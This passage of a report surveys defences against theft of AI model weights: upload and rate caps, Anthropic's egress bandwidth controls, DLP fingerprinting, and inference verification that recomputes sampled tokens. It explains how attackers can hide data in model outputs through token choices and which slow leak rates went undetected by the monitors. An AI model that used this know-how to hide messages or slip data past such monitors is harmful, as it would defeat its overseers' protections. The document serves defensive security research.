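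GE's investigation began with a tip from the FBI. In November 2017, agents in Cincinnati working on an unrelated case learned that Zheng had given a talk at a university in Nanjing that summer. They suspected that the talk contained GE's proprietary information, and the FBI's Albany office told the company. GE's director of cybersecurity then found more than 400 encrypted files on Zheng's work computer, something he had never seen an employee do. In June 2018 GE secretly installed software that recorded Zheng's screen whenever he took certain actions. About three weeks later, 13 months after the first of the hidden emails, it recorded him taking the 40 files on carbon seals.

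The software worked because it recorded what Zheng did before and while he hid the files. A gateway that inspected the email afterwards would have found only a picture. This fits the Swiss researchers' argument that a DLP tool has to inspect data before a malicious insider can change it. But GE was watching one person it already suspected. Recording every engineer's screen would be far more intrusive, and somebody would have to review the recordings.

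In March 2022 a jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, one of twelve counts against him. The judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a $7,500 fine and one year of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024.

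### How often thieves hide what they take

Zheng may have taken far more with a thumb drive, a simpler method, than through the hidden emails. BloombergQuint's *GE Engineer Accused of Smuggling Company Data for Own Venture* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, GE had determined that he probably used a thumb drive to take at least 19,020 files. That was an allegation at the start of the case.

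The available counts of other thefts also point to everyday routes. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts recorded in a database at Carnegie Mellon University. The thieves used work email in 30% of cases, removable media such as USB drives in 30%, and remote network access in 28%. *How Is Your Data Getting Out?* (2015), a Dark Reading article promoting a report by the security company McAfee, attributed 25% of thefts over a network to file-transfer and tunnelling protocols, 24% to web protocols and 14% to email.

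These figures do not measure steganography, because they count only the route by which the data left. Designs hidden in an emailed picture would count as email. Hanley and colleagues also chose their 50 cases from a pool of 64 because those cases had probably left technical traces that monitoring could detect, so the best-hidden thefts are likely to be missing. All the cases were public, whereas respondents to a survey the team cites said that organisations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without going to the police or taking legal action.

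Known cases of steganography are probably few both because thieves seldom use it and because victims seldom notice it. A thief has little reason to use it if a USB drive will do. But Zheng's emails came to light only after an unrelated FBI investigation, and Provos and Honeyman's detector missed more than half of the messages hidden by some programs. The number of unnoticed thefts therefore can't be inferred from the known cases.

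The small number of known cases is weak evidence that a laboratory is safe from steganography. If thieves avoid it mainly because easier methods work, they have more reason to use it against a laboratory that has blocked USB drives and personal email. The state-backed groups at the top of RAND's scale also have the specialists to do it well.

### Large weights and short secrets

A laboratory therefore has to assume that it will miss some hidden messages. The damage depends heavily on the size of the secret. In a demonstration, Provos and Honeyman hid the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark* in a photograph without visibly changing it. The compressed chapter took up about 14,700 bits, or less than two kilobytes. At that rate, a thief would need more than a billion photographs to hide two terabytes of weights. The thief could hide more in each photograph, but larger messages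 are easier to detect. A laboratory could also notice millions of photographs leaving a server that should not be sending any, even without a steganography detector.

A limit on total traffic also restricts hidden channels, without anyone having to examine the images that might carry them. At 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book called a high rate, leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 5,000 years, while leaking a one-page training recipe would take four minutes. The Orange Book addressed very slow channels because a few stolen pages could do serious harm. If a laboratory were protecting only the weights, it could tolerate channels thousands of times faster.

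It should also be easier to restrict what servers that hold weights can send than to restrict office computers. Borders had to predict the requests of ten people who browsed freely, but a laboratory can decide in advance what a training server may send and to which machines. That should leave little unexplained traffic to hide data in. A server that answers the public is harder to restrict because its answers are long and varied and could carry hidden data, although the laboratory can compare them with the output of a trusted machine.

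Lampson's doubt about finding every channel still applies. A limit at the network gateway applies to all data that passes through it, however well hidden, but not to a storage drive that someone carries out of the building. If the data can leave through several outlets, the laboratory has to add up their capacities.

Capacity limits also give little protection to keys and passwords that unlock larger secrets. Laboratories can encrypt stored weights, but an encryption key is typically only 256 bits long and could be leaked in about four minutes at one bit per second. A thief who already had the encrypted file could then decrypt the weights. Laboratories therefore have to protect keys and passwords by restricting who and what can read them. Research notes, training recipes and the few lines of code that make training cheaper need the same protection, because any of them could be small enough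 to leak under a limit that makes stealing the weights impractical.

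## Limiting how much data can leave

Because model weights are so large, the simplest way to limit a leak is to cap the total amount of data that may leave, whatever it contains. The equipment enforcing the cap only has to count bytes.

### Setting a cap

Administrators first measure how much data each server sends and where it goes, for long enough to include the busiest days. They then set a cap slightly above the legitimate peak and choose what happens when traffic reaches it. The network equipment can alert somebody, cut the connection, or hold the transfer rate at the cap. Holding the rate at the cap, called rate limiting, works even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

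Under a rate limit, the time a thief needs is the size of the stolen data divided by the rate:

time = size / rate

Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which are eight bits each. One terabyte is therefore 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 bits per second, sending it would take 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years. A 20-kilobyte document is 160,000 bits and would take about 27 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for faster connections.

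| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send a 20-kilobyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | About 2,500 years | 27 minutes |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Under a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Under a second |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a second |

A laboratory can also calculate its limit from the delay it wants. For the theft of one terabyte to take a year, it would have to keep outgoing traffic to about 250 kilobits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day, and the document would still get out in less than a second.

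The right size to use in the formula is uncertain. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that compression can shrink the copy a thief needs. A laboratory should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

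Companies have had less use for caps on outgoing data because personal records are small. The attackers who breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 took data on nearly 150 million people over about two and a half months before anyone noticed. If each record took up 200 bytes, the stolen data would total about 30 gigabytes, which averages about 36 kilobits per second over that period. Few companies would notice that much extra traffic. At the same rate, one terabyte of weights would take about seven years to transfer.

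### Greenblatt's case for upload limits

The public case for capping how much data weight servers can send comes mainly from *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt did not claim to have invented the idea and was unsure who had.

The post assumes that an attacker has completely taken over the servers that run the model. If those servers can send out less data over the model's whole working life than the weights contain, the attacker cannot get a full copy out over the network, even if nobody ever discovers the break-in. This cap on total data is stronger than a cap on the rate, which only delays the theft.

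Such a cap is practical only if the model's total output is not much larger than the model itself. Greenblatt thought this plausible for a laboratory's best model, because a laboratory that expected to run the model on vastly more text than it had used in training would do better to spend more on training and get a better model. A common rule of thumb was to train models on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt inferred from this that the number of tokens a model generates might be in the same range as its number of weights.

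That inference is rather loose. Greenblatt also said that a model might process up to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, which would be 2,000 tokens per weight. But many of those would be customers' prompts, which the data centre does not need to send back out.

The post gives the example of an imagined future model with 100 terabytes of weights. The model generates a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in all. Whether that output is larger than the weights depends on how compactly the laboratory can send it. The last row below is Greenblatt's optimistic case. The other two rows repeat the calculation for less compact output, with plain text at about four bytes per token.

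| Data sent per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (plain text) | 3,200 terabytes | 32 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 terabytes | The same size |
| 0.1 bits | 10 terabytes | One-tenth as large |

To get near the bottom row, Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model, and the outer one serves customers using a weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, whose theft the laboratory could tolerate. A copy of the weak model also runs in the inner centre. When the strong model writes an answer, the inner centre sends only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions, and the outer centre uses its own copy to rebuild the text. Words that the weak model would have predicted require almost no data to be sent. Borders and Prakash only discounted predictable bytes when they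 measured web traffic, whereas Greenblatt's scheme avoids sending them.

Fabien Roger tested the compression on small open models and got below one bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write answers that the weak one can easily predict. To reduce outgoing data further, the post also suggests keeping drafts and intermediate reasoning inside and having researchers who use the model heavily work from machines next to it.

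Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers into physical theft, and upload restrictions about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence, even without a strong guarantee. Greenblatt claimed no expertise in security and had not had experts review the post, so these are an informed outsider's estimates. The main doubt was the ratio of the volume of model output to the size of the weights, which laboratories can estimate much better than outsiders can. In a discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong, a reply defending the proposal called it "a core assumption" that the two are comparable in size.

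### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had put a version of the idea into practice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where weights are kept. When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is copying the weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic said that many of the 100-odd controls in the same package followed established practice elsewhere, but the full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the bandwidth controls experimental.

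The limits were not yet as low as Anthropic wanted. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It reported that setting limits had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

The controls were still in use in February 2026, when an Anthropic risk report listed them first among ten notable protections for weights. The report said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than preventing it. Anthropic did not intend its protections as a whole to stop state attackers with novel methods, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. These exclusions roughly cover OC4 and OC5 on RAND's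 scale and the most dangerous insiders in OC3.

Anthropic's October 2026 safety roadmap update does not mention bandwidth limits by name. The omission is weak evidence that anything changed, because Anthropic removes details of its current protections from the public version. The roadmap describes work on isolated networks, and the 2025 report had described bandwidth limits as preparation for such networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

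None of these documents states the actual limits or reports a test of how long a theft would take under them, so outsiders can't tell which row of the first table Anthropic's controls belong in.

### A hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. It is a preliminary draft for a nonprofit task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that run only approved software. Hardware at the boundary of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave. This limit is meant to hold even if an attacker gets past the other defences undetected.

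The draft leaves each laboratory to choose the number, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Like Greenblatt, Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. They say that a laboratory needs other controls if this is false. A laboratory can help make the assumption true by moving work that needs a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, and sending out combined results instead of raw ones.

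The draft covers an internal research network with no outside connections, so its enclaves never handle requests from the public. A laboratory has much more control over how much data its own researchers take out of an enclave than over how much text millions of customers request.

### Busy public services

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites RAND in saying that providers of public AI services often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. One of its examples is a one-terabyte model on a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would have the weights in about a day.

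Over a year, such a service would send out several hundred times as much data as its model contains, so a cap on total output could not work without enormous compression. Greenblatt anticipated part of this problem and expected upload limits to suit a laboratory's best model better than the cheaper models that most customers use. The cheaper models are smaller and produce more text, so their ratio of output to model size is higher.

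A rate limit still helps, because a thief probably cannot use all of the traffic. Most of it is answers to real customers, who would notice if they got nonsense. If one terabyte left each day and the thief could use only 1% of it, stealing a terabyte would take 100 days instead of one. Nobody knows the percentage for a working service, but the laboratory can lower it, for instance by recomputing a sample of answers on a trusted machine.

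Pictures, speech and video make the cap harder to set. Brown and colleagues assumed that a text-only user receives about 30 kilobytes a day, while one who also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives more than a gigabyte. A cap high enough for video would be very loose for text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that assemble the final output, so that the tight limit can stay on the model's servers. They still call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences available.

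### Adding up the servers

A limit that looks strict for one server can still let data leave a data centre quickly. At 10 kilobits per second, one server would need 25 years to send a terabyte. Ten thousand servers with the same limit could send it in 22 hours if each sent a different part. Rinberg and colleagues use a theft spread across many servers as their example of one too fast for people to interrupt.

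The laboratory therefore has to cap the combined traffic, preferably at a point that the servers cannot tamper with. Greenblatt imagined a building where every data cable passes through a single entrance. Splitters on the cables would feed several independent monitors, some built from different hardware in case one manufacturer's parts had a backdoor. The cables would be physically unable to carry the weights out quickly.

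Limiting how much data can leave is harder when the weights are in several companies' buildings, because a tight cap in one building does not protect a copy in another. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its best model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says it requires outside partners to have equivalent security and lists examples, such as access approval and audit logs. The examples do not include bandwidth limits, though the list may not be complete.

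### Copying between data centres

Laboratories sometimes have to move their own weights. If a cap is low enough that stealing a terabyte would take a year, copying a terabyte to a new data centre would take just as long, so somebody has to grant an exception. An attacker who can create an exception, or use one that somebody forgot to close, does not need to defeat the cap. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its planned improvements, though it was referring to its security controls in general. An exception is less risky if it covers one transfer to one destination and then expires.

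The draft SL5 standard would allow no exceptions for network transfers. It forbids direct connections between enclaves in different buildings and requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted storage devices under physical guard. This is an inconvenience for moving a finished model, but a more serious problem for training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates throughout. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training might become infeasible, and they mention a daily exchange of updates by courier only as a speculative alternative. They are asking for evidence on whether long-distance network links could be made secure enough to relax the rule.

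### Using the time a cap buys

How useful a delay is depends on what the laboratory does with it. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by speed. A very fast theft is over before anybody can intervene, so only an automatic limit can stop it. A theft that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to notice it and cut the connection. If a theft takes many months or years, the model may have lost most of its value by the time the thief has all of it.

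A rate limit can slow a theft, but if the theft would still take only weeks, the limit achieves little unless somebody is watching and has the authority to act. An automatic cutoff doesn't have to wait for a person, but it might disconnect paying customers when a popular product launch increases traffic. A laboratory can reduce this risk by combining a fixed cap with an alert at a lower level, so that people investigate a surge before it reaches the cap. The draft SL5 standard similarly supplements its hardware limit with monitoring.

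The slow end of the range is safer for the laboratory, but how much safer depends on how quickly models go out of date. A thief might be willing to wait six months for a model that is still close to the best available. If the main worry is misuse rather than competition, the wait may need to be much longer, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

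An attacker who cannot get the weights out can still run the model on the laboratory's own computers. Redwood Research considered this probably much less harmful than theft, but thought it could still cause huge problems. Because this attacker, unlike a thief with a copy, depends on the laboratory's computers, the laboratory can end the misuse by finding the intrusion and cutting off access.

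## Comparing what leaves with a trusted reference

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) calls this the main challenge of upload limits. A thief who controls the servers can try to use that room to send out weights. To check for this, the laboratory can compare the outgoing data with a reference it trusts. DLP tools have long compared outgoing data with registered copies of sensitive files. Since 2025, researchers have also worked out what an honest server would have sent and compared a model's answers with that.

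### Hashes, exact data matching and fingerprints

The simplest reference is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two different files that share one. The organisation hashes its confidential files and keeps the results in a register. The DLP tool then hashes every outgoing file and looks up the hash in the register. At 32 bytes per hash, a register of a million files takes up 32 megabytes, and an unregistered file has practically no chance of setting off an alarm.

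The weakness is that any edit produces a completely different hash. If the organisation has registered "the cat sat on the mat" and someone sends out "the cat sat on a mat", the hashes don't match and the tool lets the sentence through.

Exact data matching applies the same idea to single records. The organisation hashes the entries in its customer database, such as surnames, account numbers and postcodes, and the tool hashes the words and numbers in each outgoing message. If a surname and an account number from the same row appear in the same message, the tool raises an alarm. A sixteen-digit order number might match a pattern for payment cards, but it won't match any of the hashed entries. The method suits data with a fixed form, and it depends on up-to-date hashes, because the tool can't detect the details of a customer who joined after the last update.

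Document fingerprints can find partial copies. The tool splits a text into short overlapping sequences of words, hashes each one and compares the two sets. With three-word sequences, both sentences about the cat contain "the cat sat" and "cat sat on". Only the registered one contains "sat on the" and "on the mat", and only the outgoing one contains "sat on a" and "on a mat". They share two of six distinct sequences:

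similarity = shared sequences / distinct sequences in either text = 2 / 6 = 0.33

The organisation chooses how similar a text must be before the tool blocks it. This formula works poorly when somebody pastes a short secret into a long message. If a 1,000-word email contained the whole registered sentence, only four of the email's roughly 998 sequences would match, for a similarity of 0.004. A tool can instead measure the share of the registered text that appears in the message, which here is 100%.

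*Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013) calls fingerprints the most natural choice for this job. Classifiers trained on examples tend to miss a confidential paragraph in an otherwise harmless document because they classify the document as a whole. Fingerprinting also works on large collections, since the tool can look up each sequence in an index instead of comparing every pair of documents. Most versions keep only a small selection of each document's sequences, which saves space with little loss of accuracy.

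A fingerprint still depends on the wording. "A feline rested on the rug" means much the same as the registered sentence but shares no three-word sequence with it, so its similarity is zero. *TIDF-DLPM* (2022) describes hashed fingerprints as faulty and bases its comparison on how distinctive each word is, which makes word order less important. That would not help here, because the two sentences share only the common words "on" and "the".

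The general problem is that data can change form and keep its value. A translated report is as useful to a competitor as the original. The organisation can register more versions or use looser comparisons, but it has to anticipate each kind of change, and looser comparisons flag more harmless documents.

### Weights in a different form

Weights have the same problem, though they contain no words to rephrase. A hash, like a rule for the file type, can catch an unaltered checkpoint that an engineer uploads by mistake. But people who run models routinely change how the numbers are stored. In 4-bit quantization, for example, a program rounds each weight to fit in half a byte instead of the usual two. The new file is about a quarter of the size and has a different hash, but the model still works, usually with some loss of quality.

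*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect when a company that serves somebody else's model has quietly made this kind of change. Its method detected the change almost perfectly, but needed up to 300 tokens of output. The rounded model's answers are evidently so similar to the original's that a few words are not enough to tell them apart.

A laboratory could also register the common rounded versions of the weights, or compare the numbers approximately instead of byte by byte. Neither method would detect an encrypted copy, which looks like random data to anyone without the key, so registering copies is much less useful against a thief, who can encrypt the weights before sending them out.

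### Recomputing a model's answer

Another approach, inference verification, checks the server's work and doesn't depend on knowing what stolen weights might look like. A trusted machine recomputes a model's answer to confirm that the claimed model really produced it. Rinberg and colleagues, whose November 2025 paper supplied the traffic figures in the previous section, developed a version of it to guard against weight theft.

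Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and can hide data in the model's answers by controlling its choice of words. Reading the answers may not reveal the hidden data. They cite a 2002 proof by Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden messages can in principle get past any practical detector that relies only on what normal text looks like.

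But the laboratory knows more than what normal text looks like. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a program called a sampler then picks one partly at random. A computer generates all the sampler's random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same prompt, weights, settings and seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked.

The Gumbel-max method, a common way of sampling, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat", and the next word has two serious candidates.

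| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beside" | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| "on" | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The model scores "on" slightly higher than "beside", but with this seed an honest server must answer "beside". If the server sends "on", a reader will notice nothing odd. A trusted machine that has the seed will find that "on" scored 0.4 lower than "beside" once the seed was applied. Karvonen and colleagues call this gap Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It is zero whenever the server sends the expected token.

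The laboratory logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and recomputes it with a trusted copy of the model and its software. The server reads in each logged answer whole and calculates, for each position, which token should have come next given the logged tokens before it. The model can do this for all positions in parallel, so checking an answer typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating one. If the server generated the answer again from scratch, the two texts would diverge after a single different token, and every later comparison would be meaningless.

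### Rounding noise

The two machines calculate slightly different scores. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, so a single unexpected token doesn't prove that something is wrong.

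Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens still matched exactly. Those that did not usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. They arranged the answers as a tree that branches wherever two answers differ, and about 95% of the points in it had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on their own machines, so much of the variation seems to come from how a busy service runs a model.

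The verification server has to allow for this noise but little else. For each token, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to produce it, given the usual amount of rounding. They classify the token as safe if this likelihood is above a threshold. If it is below, they classify the token as suspicious if it was among the model's few highest-scoring candidates and dangerous if it was not.

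### How much an accepted answer can hide

This leads to a limit on hidden data that holds whatever code the thief uses. If only one token is acceptable at some position, the server has no choice there and can convey nothing. If two are acceptable, the choice between them can convey one bit. In general:

hidden bits in one token ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

Adding up the bits each token could hide gives the most data an answer could hide without failing the check. A server free to send any of the roughly 152,000 tokens in a Qwen model's vocabulary could convey about 17 bits per token. If 98 of every 100 positions had one acceptable token and the other two had two each, the average would be 0.02 bits per token.

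Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Each model replied to 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, writing up to 500 tokens per reply. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the data that a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. They calculated the most that any attack could achieve, rather than testing a particular one. The calculation assumes the best case for the thief, in which an accomplice outside knows the seeds and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities. They expect real thefts to be much slower.

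That would leave a thief only 5 gigabytes a day on the terabyte-a-day service described earlier. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold improvement is relative to a server that can send any tokens, including gibberish. A thief who had to keep the answers readable could already send only well below 17 bits per token, so the check is less than 200 times better than simply looking for gibberish. The limit it sets, about 0.1 bits per token, is the more useful number.

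The false-positive rate that Rinberg and colleagues report, below 0.01% or one in 10,000, also needs careful reading. They formally define the rate over whole responses, but their experiments measure it over individual tokens and count only those in the dangerous category. In the results they plot, up to another 0.5% of tokens could be classed as suspicious. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain one. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token, produces 250 billion tokens. Checking them all would raise 25 million false alarms daily, and checking one answer in 10,000 would still raise 2,500, so a security team could not investigate every flag.

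### What the laboratory has to trust

Checking a sample of answers takes little compute. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for about every 200,000 chips serving customers would be enough to detect a theft with near certainty. But the sampled answers will already have been sent, so sampling can detect a theft but not prevent it. A laboratory could instead hold each answer until it passes the check and replace any that fail, but the laboratory would then have to check every answer, and customers would have to wait.

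The method depends on the verification server being trustworthy, and whoever broke into the main servers may try to break into that one too. The verification server is easier to defend than the main servers because it can be slow, its code can be simple, and it only needs to send out a verdict, so the laboratory can put a very tight limit on its outgoing data. Several teams could each run a verification server independently.

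The log must also be complete and accurate, since an answer that leaves without an entry never gets checked. Even a small change to data changes its hash, so hashes are poor at recognizing disguised copies of stolen data but good for protecting a log, where any change should raise an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping hashes of all the records in a ledger that several systems can check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device at the edge of a data centre that hashes all traffic in both directions. They designed it for international agreements, where inspectors are checking on the data centre's own operator. If the operator later produced a false record of what the data centre had sent, its hash would not match the one from the device.

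The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verification server will select, and must not control the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent on the second point. Their description of the attacker lets outsiders choose the seed for a request, but their trust assumptions rule this out, because anyone who can choose seeds can send information through the choice. To be safe, a laboratory should generate all seeds on a trusted machine and not let customers set them.

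The limit applies only to the tokens in the answers, not to the timing of messages, engineers' access or stolen hardware. The check also doesn't stop a customer from collecting genuine answers to train an imitation of the model.

The experiments also leave some practical questions open. The models were small by frontier standards, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to verify. They think the check could cover it with minor changes, although some versions would let a thief hide more data. They did test somewhat longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, which made the check only slightly worse.

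### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief might change so little in each answer that no single answer looks unusual. The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a method. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

Their method resembles a gambler who starts with a stake of $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is misbehaving. After each answer, the monitor notes whether it contains an unexpected token where the two leading candidates were not close to a tie, because rounding noise rarely explains such a mismatch. It then multiplies the stake by

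1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the stake by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, these average out to exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect to get richer. Only a server that produces too many mismatches will make the stake grow steadily.

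The alarm goes off at $200. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville implies that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 200, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they have underestimated q, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the system's life to 1%. In fact, they run seven such bets, each with a different definition of "not close to a tie", and use the average stake.

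They simulated two kinds of attacker, only one of which could see the random numbers and so stay closer to ordinary noise. For each model, they assembled 1,000 streams of 250 answers by resampling a smaller set. The last column gives the results for the fastest of three leak rates they tried with the better-informed attacker.

| Model | Honest answers with at least one mismatch | Attacker without the random numbers: typical answers before the alarm | Attacker with the random numbers: streams detected |
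|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0% |

The monitor detected every stream from the attacker without the random numbers and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 classification with an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule flagged nearly every honest stream and none of the streams from the attacker without the random numbers. The test is not quite fair to the earlier work, which never recommended such a rule. But a stream of 250 answers, each about 200 tokens long, contains about 50,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens would produce about five false alarms per stream.

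The results in the bottom two rows are less encouraging. Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, and most frontier models now have this design. These two had three to four times as many honest mismatches per token as the others, which gave the attacker more mismatches to hide among. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to attribute the difference to the design, since the models also run on different software. They recommend measuring the noise separately for each deployment, and again whenever the software or the mix of prompts changes, because the 1% guarantee holds only while conditions match those of the original measurements.

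The undetected attacks were slow. The fastest one on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a terabyte from a service that outputs a terabyte a day would take nearly three years, even if the attacker used all of its output. As with other capacity limits, short secrets remain exposed, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit in a few dozen answers.

### Removing the noise

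All of the remaining room for hidden data comes from rounding noise, so a laboratory can shrink that room by making its servers' results reproducible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this noise isn't random. A server performs its additions in an order that depends on its hardware, its software, how it divides the model among chips, and how many requests it is processing together. Someone who knows these four things and has the exact weights can reproduce the result to the last bit. The first three seldom change, and logging the number of requests takes one integer per step.

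Cankaya tested this with widely used, unmodified software and found identical results whenever the conditions were the same, except with a few compressed models whose software let chips add numbers in no fixed order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced about 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small model. With exact results, the verification server can check whether each token matches instead of estimating how likely it is.

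The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models or chips from other manufacturers, although the repeated runs on real hardware included several mixture-of-experts models. A laboratory that has additional hardware matching its main servers could do without the program.

Another approach is to rewrite the server software so that the number of requests doesn't affect the output. Early versions were slow, with Cankaya estimating a slowdown of about 20% for the software Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025. DeepSeek reported very little slowdown for its V4 model in April 2026, and according to *Vosti* (2026), related modes are now available in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service built on exact repetition, in which independent machines rerun a request and settle disputes by checking whether the outputs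 are identical.

Reproducible servers would still need the log and the verification server, because an attacker who controls a machine can bypass its intended software. Only comparing the machine's output with the verification server's will reveal that.

### Large services and early deployments

Even 0.1 bits per token adds up on a very large service. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues considered a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

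200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate a terabyte would leave in less than three days. This is consistent with the estimate of more than 200 days, because the imagined data centre produces well over 100 times as much text. The three-day figure is also a worst case, in which every chip is always busy and the attacker controls every answer. But because the time depends on traffic, a laboratory has to multiply the limit by its own traffic rather than rely on the 200-day estimate. A laboratory that expects to grow has a strong reason to remove the noise as well.

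The same comparison also finds ordinary faults, which gives laboratories another reason to run it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely words, so that some English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some matched the reference version's use of software tools only 61% to 72% of the time. In their own experiments, Token-DiFR reliably detected simulated bugs and wrong settings. It was less sensitive when the honest servers used two different types of chip, because the check then had to tolerate differences between the chips.

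Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would attach a kind of signature to a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to specific weights. In a 2026 progress update, it reported that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. How well this would protect against theft depends on whether it also checks the random choices the sampler makes when picking words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a method that examines only the model's internal calculations can confirm that the right model processed a text, but not that the model's sampler chose the words. A server could therefore pass such a test with an answer that contained a hidden message.

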